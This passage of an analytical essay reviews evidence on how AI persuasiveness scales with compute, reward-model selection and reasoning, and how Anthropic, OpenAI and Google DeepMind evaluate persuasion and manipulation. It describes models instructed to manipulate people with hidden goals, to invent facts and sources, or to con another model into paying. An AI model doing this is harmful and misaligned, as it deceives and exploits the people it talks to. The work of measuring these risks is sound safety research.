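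A simple formula shows why consistency would matter. If the persuasiveness of the candidate replies follows a bell curve, the expected gain from selecting one reply is

gain = r × s × m.

Here, s is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the candidates, r is the correlation between predicted and actual persuasiveness, and m is how many standard deviations above average the best candidate is expected to be. For 12 candidates, m is about 1.63. If s is 1 point and r is 0.5, selection gains about 0.8 points. If s is 0.5 points instead, it gains about 0.4.

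The formula also implies diminishing returns to the number of candidates. The third experiment used 20 candidates instead of 12, which raises m by only 15%, to about 1.87. An inaccurate reward model also limits the gain, because when r is low, the highest-scoring reply is often not the most persuasive one.

### A small model that matches a much larger one

Selection raised the persuasive effect of Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg and colleagues write in the preprint that this made the model "as or more persuasive" than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.55 in the same experiment. Llama's lead of 0.4 points is well within the margin of error of roughly 1.4 points, so the data are better evidence that the two models are equally persuasive than that Llama is more persuasive.

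With selection, the 8-billion-parameter model was 1.3 points more persuasive than Llama-3.1-405B without it, with a margin of error of about 0.9 points. The larger model took about 50 times as much compute to train.

However, a version of GPT-4o scored each of the small model's candidate replies. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with limited computing resources could use such techniques to build highly persuasive systems. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't show that a small reward model would select replies as well as GPT-4o did.

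The reward model also changes the cost of each reply. At two operations per parameter for each token, writing 12 candidates with the small model takes

2 × (8 × 10^9) × 12 ≈ 1.9 × 10^11 operations

per token of reply length. A single reply from the 405-billion-parameter model takes 8.1 × 10^11, more than four times as much. But the reward model then has to read all 12 candidates. If GPT-4o, whose size is unknown, used 405 billion parameters for each token, reading the candidates would take about 9.7 × 10^12 operations per token of reply length, and the whole system would use about 12 times as much compute per reply as the large Llama model on its own. The small model therefore saves a great deal of pre-training compute but not necessarily any compute at the time of reply.

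### Converting the gain into pre-training compute

To compare selection with scale, one can ask how much extra pre-training would give the same gain. At the pooled slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the 2.32-point gain equals

2.32 / 1.59 ≈ 1.46 tenfold increases,

and 10^1.46 is about 29. Selection was thus worth about as much as 29 times the pre-training compute. The table repeats the calculation for the other results and for the slope among chat-tuned models, 1.83 points.

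| Method and models | Gain in points | Equivalent compute at 1.59 | Equivalent compute at 1.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection, open models | 2.32 | 29 times | 19 times |
| Selection, developer post-trained models | 0.63 | 2.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Imitation, open models | 0.26 (not significant) | 1.5 times | 1.4 times |

The chat-tuned slope is the fairer one for the open models, but neither slope is a safe guide for developer post-trained models.

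These equivalents are very sensitive to the slope because it determines an exponent. Over the 95% interval for the pooled slope, the figure of 29 ranges from about 12 to about 150, even with the gain fixed at 2.32 points. The two Llama models in the table of persuasive effects imply a slope of only about 1 point per tenfold increase, which would make selection worth roughly 200 times the compute. However, two models are too few to give a reliable slope.

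The conversion also leaves out the compute needed to train GPT-4o, the extra compute for every reply, and the tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants used to train the reward model, so it doesn't compare the total resources required. The team trained the reward model and tested the method on the same broad set of political issues, so the gain might be smaller on unfamiliar topics.

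The gain from selection also can't be repeated. On a log-linear curve, another 29-fold increase in pre-training compute would add another 2.32 points, but selecting again from the same candidates would add nothing, and adding more candidates would help less and less.

### Whether the gains add up

If the gains from scale and selection are additive, selection should help small and large models equally. But if selection replaces scale by correcting weaknesses that a larger model doesn't have, it should help the larger model little or not at all.

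The Llama results rule out complete replacement. Averaged over the versions with and without imitation, selection added 2.7 points to the 8-billion-parameter model and 2.1 to the 405-billion-parameter model. The smaller model may have gained more, but the difference of 0.6 points has a margin of error of about 0.9. The results are consistent with simple addition, but also with partial replacement, in which selection narrows the gap between small and large models without closing it.

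Developer post-training seems to reduce the gain from selection more than scale does. Selection added about 2 points to Llama-3.1-405B's persuasive effect. For the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model of similar scale, selection slightly lowered the effect in the second experiment and added only 0.27 points in the third. OpenAI's post-training may already have made GPT-4o's replies more uniform, which would fit the consistency explanation.

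But selection also helped strong persuaders. In the third experiment, it raised GPT-4.5's effect from 10.5 to 11.8 points and the newer GPT-4o's from 11.8 to 12.7. These two models were the most persuasive before selection, and they gained more than Grok-3 or the older GPT-4o, though the differences between the gains could be due to chance.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the combined effect of the best model, instructions, personalization and post-training. They used part of their data to predict which combinations would persuade most, then measured the effect in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. The average effect was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The gains evidently accumulate to some extent, but this estimate doesn't show how much each component contributed or whether they overlapped.

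### Reasoning before a reply

Many recent models can use more compute to reason before they answer. This might help a model anticipate objections or choose the facts that matter most to the person it is talking to. But it might also lead the model to notice weaknesses in its case and add caveats. A brief search found no experiment in which people talked with the same model at different levels of reasoning, so the effect on human persuasion remains open.

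The newest large experiment, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, doesn't show whether more reasoning makes models more persuasive. It tested several models that can reason before replying, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but didn't compare different amounts of reasoning. The models replied after less than a second on average, which suggests that they did little reasoning. If so, they out-persuaded championship debaters without much reasoning.

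The closest evidence comes from an experiment with a language model as the audience. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had models argue for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions that the listening model had first answered correctly, and measured how often the listener switched to the wrong answer. Three of the persuading models had a setting that turned reasoning on or off. When the listener couldn't see the reasoning, turning it on changed the success rate by −8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −2.4 for Qwen3-32B and +1.7 for Hunyuan-7B.

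Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning sometimes introduces conflicting content into the argument. This seems especially likely when the assigned answer is false, because careful reasoning tends to lead to the correct one. The problem might be smaller for political opinions, which usually have no correct answer.

Showing the listener the reasoning as well as the argument raised the success rate by about 21 percentage points on average, but most of this gain seems to come from length. In a follow-up test, the rate was 46.3% without the reasoning and 65.8% with it. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length produced a rate of 62.3%, and repeating the conclusion produced 70.9%. People would presumably find a page of padding odd rather than convincing, so this result is weak evidence about human readers.

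There is better evidence that people respond to the amount of visible text in a reply. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limits on length and speed lowered the models' persuasive effect by 4.2 points. The limits also cut the average reply from 294 words to about 55, and the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Writing five times as many words takes roughly five times as much compute, so longer replies may be a way to increase persuasion with relatively little compute, at least until readers lose patience.

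The restricted models also waited about 92 seconds before each reply, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of speed. A test of hidden reasoning would have the same problem, since reasoning takes time and may lead to longer answers. Researchers would need to vary the amount of reasoning while keeping the length and timing of the replies the same.

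## What AI developers have measured in their own models

Outsiders have to guess the sizes of most commercial models, but their developers know them. A developer could test its own models on the same issues, with the same kind of participants, and plot the results against the compute used to train each model. No developer seems to have published such a curve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have instead compared successive models with one another, or compared a model with another source of arguments. Each company uses its own measures, and none can be converted directly into a persuasive effect in points.

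### Anthropic's five Claude models

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, the first developer study to report a scaling trend. It compared five Anthropic models in two classes. The compact class contained Claude Instant 1.2 and the newer Claude 3 Haiku. The frontier class, for larger and more capable models, contained Claude 1.3, Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus.

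The researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as ethical rules for space exploration. They wrote 56 claims, covering both sides of each topic. They then used four prompts to have the models write arguments of about 250 words for these claims. Three of the prompts were instructions to convince a sceptic, to use expert rhetoric and to use logical reasoning. The fourth allowed the model to invent facts and sources. For comparison, three participants wrote arguments for each claim, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus. The study had 3,832 participants.

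Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it and rated their support again. Three people read each argument, and a model's score was the average change across all its arguments. Within each class, every newer model scored higher than the one before. Of the five models, Claude 3 Opus scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. Human-written arguments scored higher than Claude 3 Opus's, but the difference was not statistically significant.

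One step on a 7-point scale is a sixth of its range, or about 17 points on a 0–100 scale. If a third of readers moved up one step and the rest did not change their rating, the average change would be about 5.6 points on the 0–100 scale. A 7-point scale is coarse enough to miss small changes, because someone whose support rises slightly may still choose the same number. Most readers in the study either gave the same rating twice or moved up by one.

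The study had no control group that rated the same claims twice without reading an argument. Instead, Anthropic showed some participants arguments by Claude 2 against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and those participants' ratings barely changed. This suggests that people were not answering at random. But someone who wants to please the researchers might report a change of mind about space exploration and still insist that water freezes at 0°C. Some of the measured change could therefore be unrelated to the quality of the arguments. Comparisons between models are safer, since this effect should be about the same for all of them.

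### A trend across generations

Anthropic describes a "general scaling trend" in which larger and more capable models are more persuasive. However, the trend is across model generations, and the company did not disclose the models' sizes, so the study can't separate the effect of size from the effects of training text and post-training.

The comparison also covers few model generations. If noise alone had determined the scores, the two compact models would have come out in order of release half the time and the three frontier models one time in six, so both would have happened together one time in twelve. The order by itself is therefore only modest evidence of a trend, although the gaps between the scores strengthen that evidence.

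Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Opus belong to the same generation, so comparing them comes closest to testing the effect of size. Opus scored higher, which is consistent with larger models being more persuasive, but the two may also differ in post-training.

The prompt that allowed invented evidence was the most persuasive overall, and it counted for a quarter of each model's score. Post-training can change how readily a model makes things up, so a model generation could score higher or lower on this prompt without becoming better or worse at arguing honestly.

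Anthropic's trend is compatible with the academic finding that Claude 3 Opus did not significantly beat a model with 7 billion parameters. Anthropic compared Opus with other Claude models, most of them older, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared it with open models from other developers. A good small model can match Opus even if Opus is more persuasive than every earlier Claude. The academic comparison was also too imprecise to rule out a real lead for Opus.

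### OpenAI's percentile test

OpenAI reported its persuasion tests in system cards, documents that developers publish with a new model to describe its abilities and risks. One of the most detailed was the December 2024 card for o1, a model trained to reason before it answers (OpenAI, 2024).

The main test used ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. OpenAI's models replied to posts that forum users had already answered, and human raters scored the models' and users' replies for persuasiveness on a five-point scale. The result is the probability that a randomly chosen model reply gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, which OpenAI treats as a rough percentile. GPT-4o, o1-preview, o1-mini and o1 all scored between about the 80th and 90th percentiles. OpenAI said it would consider a result above the 95th percentile clearly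 superhuman.

Press accounts of the same test put GPT-3.5 (2022) at the 38th percentile, o1-mini (September 2024) at the 77th, and o1 in the high 80s. The o1-mini figure is slightly below the range in the o1 card, so these numbers are best read as approximate. They show a large improvement between 2022 and 2024, but OpenAI changed both its training methods and the scale of its models during those years.

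This kind of percentile shows how persuasive raters think a reply is. It doesn't measure a persuasive effect, because nobody checks whether the raters' own opinions change, and a reader may admire an argument without being persuaded by it.

The percentile also shows how often a model's replies beat human ones, but not by how much. If every human reply moved readers by between 1.0 and 1.2 points and every model reply moved them by 1.3, the model would win every comparison and score 100, even though the difference would be too small to matter. The score also depends on the forum users, many of whom may have written their replies quickly. A model can beat most such replies and still lose to a skilled writer. In the same card, OpenAI concluded that o1 did not outperform top human writers, and rated its persuasion risk as medium.

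Percentiles can even create the appearance of a ceiling. Suppose the scores of model and human replies follow bell curves of equal width, and the model's average is d standard deviations higher. The probability that a model reply wins is then

P = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A lead of 1.2 standard deviations gives a percentile of 80, a lead of 1.8 gives 90 and a lead of 2.3 gives 95. Moving from 90 to 95 takes about the same improvement as moving from 50 to 64. A model series that improved at a perfectly steady rate would seem to slow down as it approached 100.

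The version of the model also matters. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* says the company ran its two human persuasion tests on a near-final version of o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The launched model had the same base but some additional post-training. OpenAI described this extra training as small and judged that the results still applied. That may well be right for o3-mini, but the gap between the two versions of GPT-4o suggests that the assumption needs checking each time.

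### OpenAI's comparisons between models

Another test in the o1 card compared generations of models directly by asking people to choose between politically persuasive texts from different models. This removes the forum users from the comparison, but it still measures which text people favour, not how much either text changes their views. One model's text could win 70% of the time whether both texts are powerful or neither is.

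OpenAI's system cards from this period also covered two tests in which a model tried to influence another model. In one, it tried to obtain a payment from its partner, and in the other, it tried to make its partner say a particular phrase. These tests are easy to repeat, and they measure whether the partner takes a specific action instead of relying on ratings of persuasiveness. But success depends on the partner as much as on the persuader. The same model might obtain payments in 70% of conversations with a gullible partner and 30% with a cautious one, so scores from two system cards are not comparable if the developer changed the partner between them. Tricking a partner into saying a phrase also does not change the partner's opinion.

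OpenAI's one potentially useful test of scale was a comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. OpenAI (2025) described GPT-4.5 as its largest model at the time, with more pre-training than GPT-4o and similar post-training methods. However, the company also used new supervision techniques and has not published the size of either model, so even perfect measurements of both models' persuasiveness would not show how much it changes with scale.

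### Persuasion in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI ran these tests partly because of its Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company looks for and what it does when it finds them. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, covered four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. OpenAI graded each from low to critical, and o1's medium rating comes from this scale.

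The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), removed persuasion from the list in April 2025. The company now tracked an ability only if the risk met five criteria:

1. There is a plausible route from the ability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
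4. Nobody could have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to undo it.

OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria, referring in particular to its definition of severe harm, but did not address each one. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, and pointed to its work on standards for labelling AI-generated content. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

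The case for removal is strongest on the third and fifth criteria. A political influence campaign is unlikely to kill thousands of people directly, and it usually works slowly enough for others to respond. In the British experiments, much of the change in opinion also faded after a month. But the fifth criterion is less clear for elections, because a country can't easily rerun a vote once opinions drift back.

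It is unclear whether persuasion meets the fourth criterion. Propaganda is old, but a system that holds millions of individual conversations at low cost did not exist in 2021, and scale and cost are explicitly part of the criterion. Randomised experiments can measure changes in opinion quite precisely, but it is harder to say how many points of change would amount to a risk of severe harm.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even made persuasion one of its new research categories, which cover abilities that don't meet all five criteria but for which the company promises to develop better tests. He considered the inclusion of persuasion a strength of the first version. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a societal or regulatory matter instead of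 a core risk.

The second version commits OpenAI to publishing its test results in each tracked category when it releases a major model. Persuasion is no longer a tracked category, so this commitment doesn't cover it, although the company said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its policy, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own, the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company takes precautions. A model reaches the level for manipulation if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and it is reasonable to expect severe harm as a result.

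Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) contains the current wording and still labels the level exploratory. The company measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so a new model doesn't have to be more manipulative than its predecessor to count. It also sets a lower alert threshold to warn when a model is approaching the critical level.

Google DeepMind recommends only moderate security for models at this level, arguing that the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society could defend itself. OpenAI made a similar argument about societal solutions when it decided instead to stop tracking persuasion.

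The framework requires a full assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. Later versions need another only if their abilities have increased enough to undermine the original safety argument, which the company can check with automated tests. This is reasonable, since experiments with people are slow. But if general ability tests don't detect a change in persuasiveness caused by post-training, the company might not repeat the human experiment when it is needed.

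### Experiments with Gemini

Before releasing Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, Google DeepMind ran an experiment with 610 people in Britain, which it describes in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Some participants talked with a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read cards with common arguments for or against the same position. The researchers measured changes in opinion, as well as willingness to sign a petition or donate.

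Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both outperformed the cards on most measures and did not differ significantly from each other. Google DeepMind concluded that the results were far below the alert threshold, but did not give a figure for that threshold in its account of the experiment.

The lack of a significant difference between the models is weak evidence that they were equally persuasive. The conversation group had 421 people. Even if that many had talked with each model, and about half had changed their position, the margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but there was no sign that this made it more effective.

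In March 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reported a much larger set of experiments. Its nine studies tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, and covered public policy, finance and health. One group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative techniques. A second group talked with a model that had the same goal but no such instructions, and that was told not to deceive. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

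After the conversations, participants could act on their views. In the policy studies, they could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a fictitious campaign group. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake a bonus on their choice. In the health studies, they chose between two invented food supplements and could exchange some of their bonus for a trial. These decisions are closer to real behaviour than ratings are, and neither of the two main academic scaling studies measured anything similar.

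The results varied by subject. In public policy, both versions of the model changed opinions and increased petition signing more than the cards did, but donations did not differ significantly. In finance, both versions changed opinions more than the cards did and led more people to stake their bonus. In health, the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences, and neither version significantly changed what people did. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

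With explicit instructions, about 30% of the model's replies in the policy studies contained at least one manipulative technique, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 9% without the instructions. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in how well the two versions changed opinions about policy, so counting manipulative techniques is a poor substitute for measuring their effect on people. The result fits the British finding that facts and evidence were the most effective strategy.

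The published results are odds ratios, which can't be read as points of opinion change. The odds of an outcome are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. An odds ratio of 2 could mean that the share of people who switched sides rose from 5% to 9.5%, or from 50% to 67%. People counted as switching if they crossed the middle of a 0–100 scale, however small the move. Because the cards were one-sided, the ratio measures how much a conversation adds to a static argument, so a model with an odds ratio of 1 may still have persuaded people.

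*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), a summary for general readers, presents the method as a toolkit for measuring manipulation "in the real world". It also cautions that behaviour in these controlled experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside them. This caution matters because the participants had only just started talking to the chatbot and had little to lose.

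### More recent reporting

Google DeepMind has the clearest continuing commitment to measuring persuasion, since its April 2026 framework kept the manipulation level. The same revision introduced lower thresholds for significant but less than severe harm from weapons and misaligned models, but not from manipulation. The company plans to study manipulation through audio, video and images, and by models that can take actions on a user's behalf. Its card for a later model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reports safety results consistent with those for Gemini 3 Pro. The scores it lists are from automated tests of content and tone, which don't measure changes in opinion.

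Anthropic studied persuasion in 2024 and said that year that it was extending the research to conversations. However, the contents of its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) include no test of how far the model changes people's opinions. The card lists tests for political bias, deception and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and the tests required by Anthropic's safety policy cover weapons, autonomy and cyberattacks.

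OpenAI's April 2025 framework leaves open whether the company will publish further persuasion scores. Meta and xAI seem to have published no human experiment comparable to Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's. Akbulut and colleagues include Meta among the developers whose model documents refer to manipulation or related ideas, but a document can do so without reporting any measurement.

### Developer and academic measurements side by side

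| Measurement | What varied | Audience | Outcome | Comparison group | Can a scaling slope be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude study, 2024 | Model generation and class | People reading one argument | Change in support, 1–7 | Human-written arguments, plus arguments against known facts | No, sizes undisclosed |
| OpenAI's ChangeMyView test | Model | Human raters | Chance of outscoring a human reply | Replies by forum users | No, sizes undisclosed and no measure of opinion change |
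| OpenAI's payment and phrase tests | Model | Another model | Whether the target pays or says the phrase | Other models | No, and no people involved |
| Gemini 3 Pro safety test, 2025 | Two model generations | People in conversation | Opinion change, petitions, donations | People reading one-sided cards | No, sizes undisclosed |
| Nine Gemini 3 Pro studies, 2026 | Instructions, subject and country | People in conversation | Opinion change and decisions | People reading one-sided cards | No, only one model |
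| Academic single-message experiment | Size of 24 models | People reading one message | Agreement, 0–100 | People who read nothing | Yes, per tenfold increase in parameters |
| Academic conversation experiments | Compute of 17 models | People in conversation | Agreement, 0–100 | Control group | Yes, per tenfold increase in compute |

Developers could fill much of this gap without revealing how large their models are. The slope between two models is

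slope = (E₂ − E₁) / log₁₀(C₂ / C₁),

where E is a model's persuasive effect and C is its training compute. Only the ratio of the two compute figures matters. If Claude 3 Opus moved readers 2 points further than Claude 3 Haiku, for example, the slope would be 2 points per tenfold increase if Opus had taken ten times the compute, and 1 point if it had taken a hundred times. The company would also have to give both models the same post-training.

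Anthropic released the arguments and ratings from its study, and Google DeepMind released the materials needed to repeat its Gemini experiments. Outside researchers with enough funding could run those experiments on chat-tuned open models of known size. That would show whether model size affects petition signing and financial decisions as well as stated opinions.

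## Whether human persuadability sets a limit

Persuasion might level off however good models become. The argument is that people's views will shift only so far in response to anything they read or hear, and that current models already produce most of that shift, so better models can add little. In their paper on the British conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories that imply "hard psychological limits to human persuadability" and say these limits may restrict further gains.

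Persuadability must have some limit, so the argument depends on what kind of limit is meant and whether models are already close to it. A measured effect could stop rising because people reach the end of the rating scale, have strong prior beliefs, stop paying attention, or can't be moved further by any argument. Only prior beliefs and the limited power of argument are limits on persuadability in the relevant sense, because the rating scale is a feature of the questionnaire and attention depends on the circumstances.

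### The end of the response scale

Because ratings stop at 100, a sample's starting opinions limit how large the average effect can be:

largest possible average effect = 100 − average agreement in the control group.

If the control group averages 80, no model can have an effect above 20 points, whatever its skill.

The end of the scale can flatten a curve long before the average reaches this bound, because some people reach the end sooner than others. Suppose a third of participants start at 40, a third at 80 and a third at 95, and three models would move everyone by 10, 20 and 40 points respectively if the scale had no end.

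| Model's effect without a scale limit | Starts at 40 | Starts at 80 | Starts at 95 | Measured average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | 10 | 5 | 8.3 |
| 20 points | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15.0 |
| 40 points | 40 | 20 | 5 | 21.7 |

Each model is twice as persuasive as the one before, but the measured effect rises first by 80% and then by only 44%. The participants' psychology does not cause this flattening.

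Average agreement in the British experiments stayed well below the top of the scale. In the second round of conversations with GPT-4o, the published figures imply that the control group averaged about 61 out of 100, which left 39 points of room, and the model raised agreement by 9 points. The scale may still have limited how far people who already agreed could move. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the models' lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of starting agreement but 3.7 at the 75th, and the authors think a lack of room may partly explain the difference.

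### The most persuasive conditions tested

The best evidence that people can be persuaded more than they are in a typical conversation comes from the 500 British conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be the most persuasive. Those conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition.

At the pooled slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in training compute, this gap of 6.5 points is worth

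6.5 / 1.59 ≈ 4.1 tenfold increases,

or about 12,000 times the compute. A forecaster who looked only at the average condition and the slope might have taken 16 points to be far out of reach, yet models available in early 2025 achieved it.

In the preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, the best conditions had an effect of 26.5 points among participants who initially disagreed with the model's position, compared with 15.2 in the average condition. The accepted manuscript gives 26.1 instead of 26.5, but still describes the effect as 74.3% above average, which matches 26.5. People who disagree usually start in the lower half of the scale, so they have plenty of room to move up. In the whole sample, the best conditions raised the effect by a similar proportion, 69%, which suggests that the upper limit of the scale did little to reduce their measured advantage.

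The 15.9 points are an observed average, not an upper bound. The researchers searched only the features they had tested, and the reward model chose among replies written under a single strategy. They point out that choosing across strategies could work better. The true limit for these issues could be 17 points or 30. The sample of 500 conversations is also small. If individual answers vary by about 20 points after adjusting for starting opinions, the margin of error is nearly 2 points.

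Any limit might be lower for honest persuasion. In the most persuasive conditions, 30% of the models' claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. However, when the researchers told Llama-3.1-405B to use made-up information, the share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points and persuasion did not increase significantly. The inaccuracies may therefore be a side effect of making many claims. If so, a more accurate model could persuade just as well.

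### Strong prior beliefs

In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire tested resistance to persuasion using beliefs that his participants had probably never heard anyone challenge, such as the value of brushing one's teeth often. A strong attack shifted these beliefs considerably, but less so if participants had first read a weak attack along with its refutation, which McGuire compared to a vaccine. His results show that people can learn to resist persuasion, and that even a nearly universal belief can be easy to shift. Resistance therefore depends on what someone has already heard, and people have heard much more about some political issues than others.

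A simple model of learning shows how strong beliefs could slow persuasion without capping it at a low level. Suppose a person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion and the new information:

new opinion = (k × starting opinion + n × position of the new information) / (k + n).

Here, n is the number of new claims, and k is the strength of the person's existing belief, measured in claims. Suppose someone starts at 40 and the new claims all support a position of 90. If k is 20, the person moves to 50 after five claims, 65 after 20 and about 73 after 40. If k is 100, the person reaches only 54 after 40 claims. A stronger belief gives each claim less weight, but in both cases additional claims keep moving the person towards 90, by smaller and smaller amounts.

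A model of this kind leaves out motivated reasoning, in which people argue against unwelcome information to protect what they believe. If that were common enough, people who opposed a position would barely change their views, or would oppose it more strongly. In the British experiments, opponents' views shifted more than average. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with an AI model, compared with 24–34% after talking with various groups of human persuaders. The human persuaders had evidently not reached the limit of what these people would accept.

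Most of these issues were ordinary policy questions, and an opponent who scores 40 out of 100 may hardly care about the subject. The results are much weaker evidence about religious commitments or party loyalty, where a low limit is more plausible.

### The case for a limit on any argument

If there is a limit to how far people can be persuaded, very different persuaders should have similar effects. Several experiments fit this pattern. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, compared conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a three-minute video of a teacher. Claude and the teacher both argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for lower, in-state tuition at state colleges. On a five-point scale, support for a set of related policies rose by 0.363 points after the conversation and 0.349 after the video,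 each equivalent to about 9 points on a 0–100 scale. The difference was not significant. In a second experiment on three issues, the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds.

Argyle and colleagues had GPT-4 argue against people's existing views on immigration or education. It used a generic message, a message tailored to the reader, a six-turn argument or a six-turn interview that helped people find their own reasons to change. All four moved opinion by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the experiments were large enough to detect differences of 2 points.

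Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, which Chen and colleagues cite, also concluded that contact from political campaigns has minimal persuasive effects in general elections. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier, one of the theorists behind the claim of hard limits, explains such small effects by arguing that people are not gullible, because they check what they hear against what they already believe and how much they trust the source. If he is right, eloquence alone would achieve little, and a more capable model would soon run out of ways to get past these checks.

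### A limit of people or a limit of the format

A plateau in one format may reflect only the limits of that format. In the experiment with the teacher's video, the chatbot had instructions to build rapport, show compassion and use simple language, and it typed a median of only 258 words per conversation. The models in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* averaged more than that in a single reply. The chatbot and the video therefore tied when both gave people rather little information. The tie did not last, as *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* later found that newer models persuaded people more than campaign advertisements did.

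Other evidence supports the same conclusion. GPT-4o changed opinions more in conversation than with a static message, so its static messages had not moved people as far as they could be moved. When researchers restricted models to human length and speed, the models did no better than coached championship debaters. Without those restrictions, the models' effect was 4.2 points higher, as one would expect if the pace and length of the conversation had been the limit.

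Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders in the same research, the persuasive effect rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of factual claims (R² = 0.89). This pattern included the unrestricted models, which averaged about 37 claims per conversation, so there is no clear sign of a plateau.

Mercier's theory gives some support to this reply. Hackenburg and colleagues cite his work both for the idea of hard psychological limits and for the prediction that conversation is especially persuasive. Both can be true if people reject bad arguments but accept good ones once someone has answered their objections. The limit would then depend partly on the quality of the answers, which better models could improve.

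The results from Argyle and colleagues are harder to explain as a limit of the format, because conversation did not clearly help. The effects may have been similar across conditions because the core arguments were very similar. But the interview supplied no new arguments and worked about as well as the other conditions, so information can't be the whole explanation.

Lasting change may have a tighter limit than immediate change. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3) when participants were questioned again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. A better model might therefore add several points to the immediate effect but very little to the lasting one.

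That follow-up measured the effects of short experimental conversations, but the effects of regular conversations might add up. This is difficult to test. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of a short article or video can last up to a week, but estimated that an experiment on repeated exposure to partisan media would need an unrealistic number of participants.

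### Attention outside paid surveys

People have to encounter a message and attend to it before it can persuade them. The median conversation in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had six turns, with model replies averaging 294 words, or nearly 1,800 words in all. Reading that takes more than 7 minutes at a typical speed of 240 words a minute. Doubling the number of claims might double the reading time, and few people would read for that long unless someone paid them.

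Chen and colleagues tested whether people would start such a conversation at all. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for chatting with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, or about 0.9%. The average effect on everyone who saw the advertisement is then

share who talk × persuasive effect among those who talk.

If the effect among people who talk to the model is 9.4 points, the average effect over all 8,253 people is about 0.08 points. Raising the effect among those who talk to 15.9 points would raise the average to only 0.14. Getting 5% of people to talk, without improving the model, would raise it to 0.47.

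The trial measured only how many people talked to the chatbot, not whether they changed their minds. The researchers noticed that people who came from the advertisements were less willing to engage with it than paid survey participants were, so the effect among those who talk might be well below 9.4 points. For comparison, the team asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in a survey would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. Their median guess was 14%, but the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

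The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones.

Low reach can also make a persuasive message look weak. Economists use the persuasion rate to correct for this:

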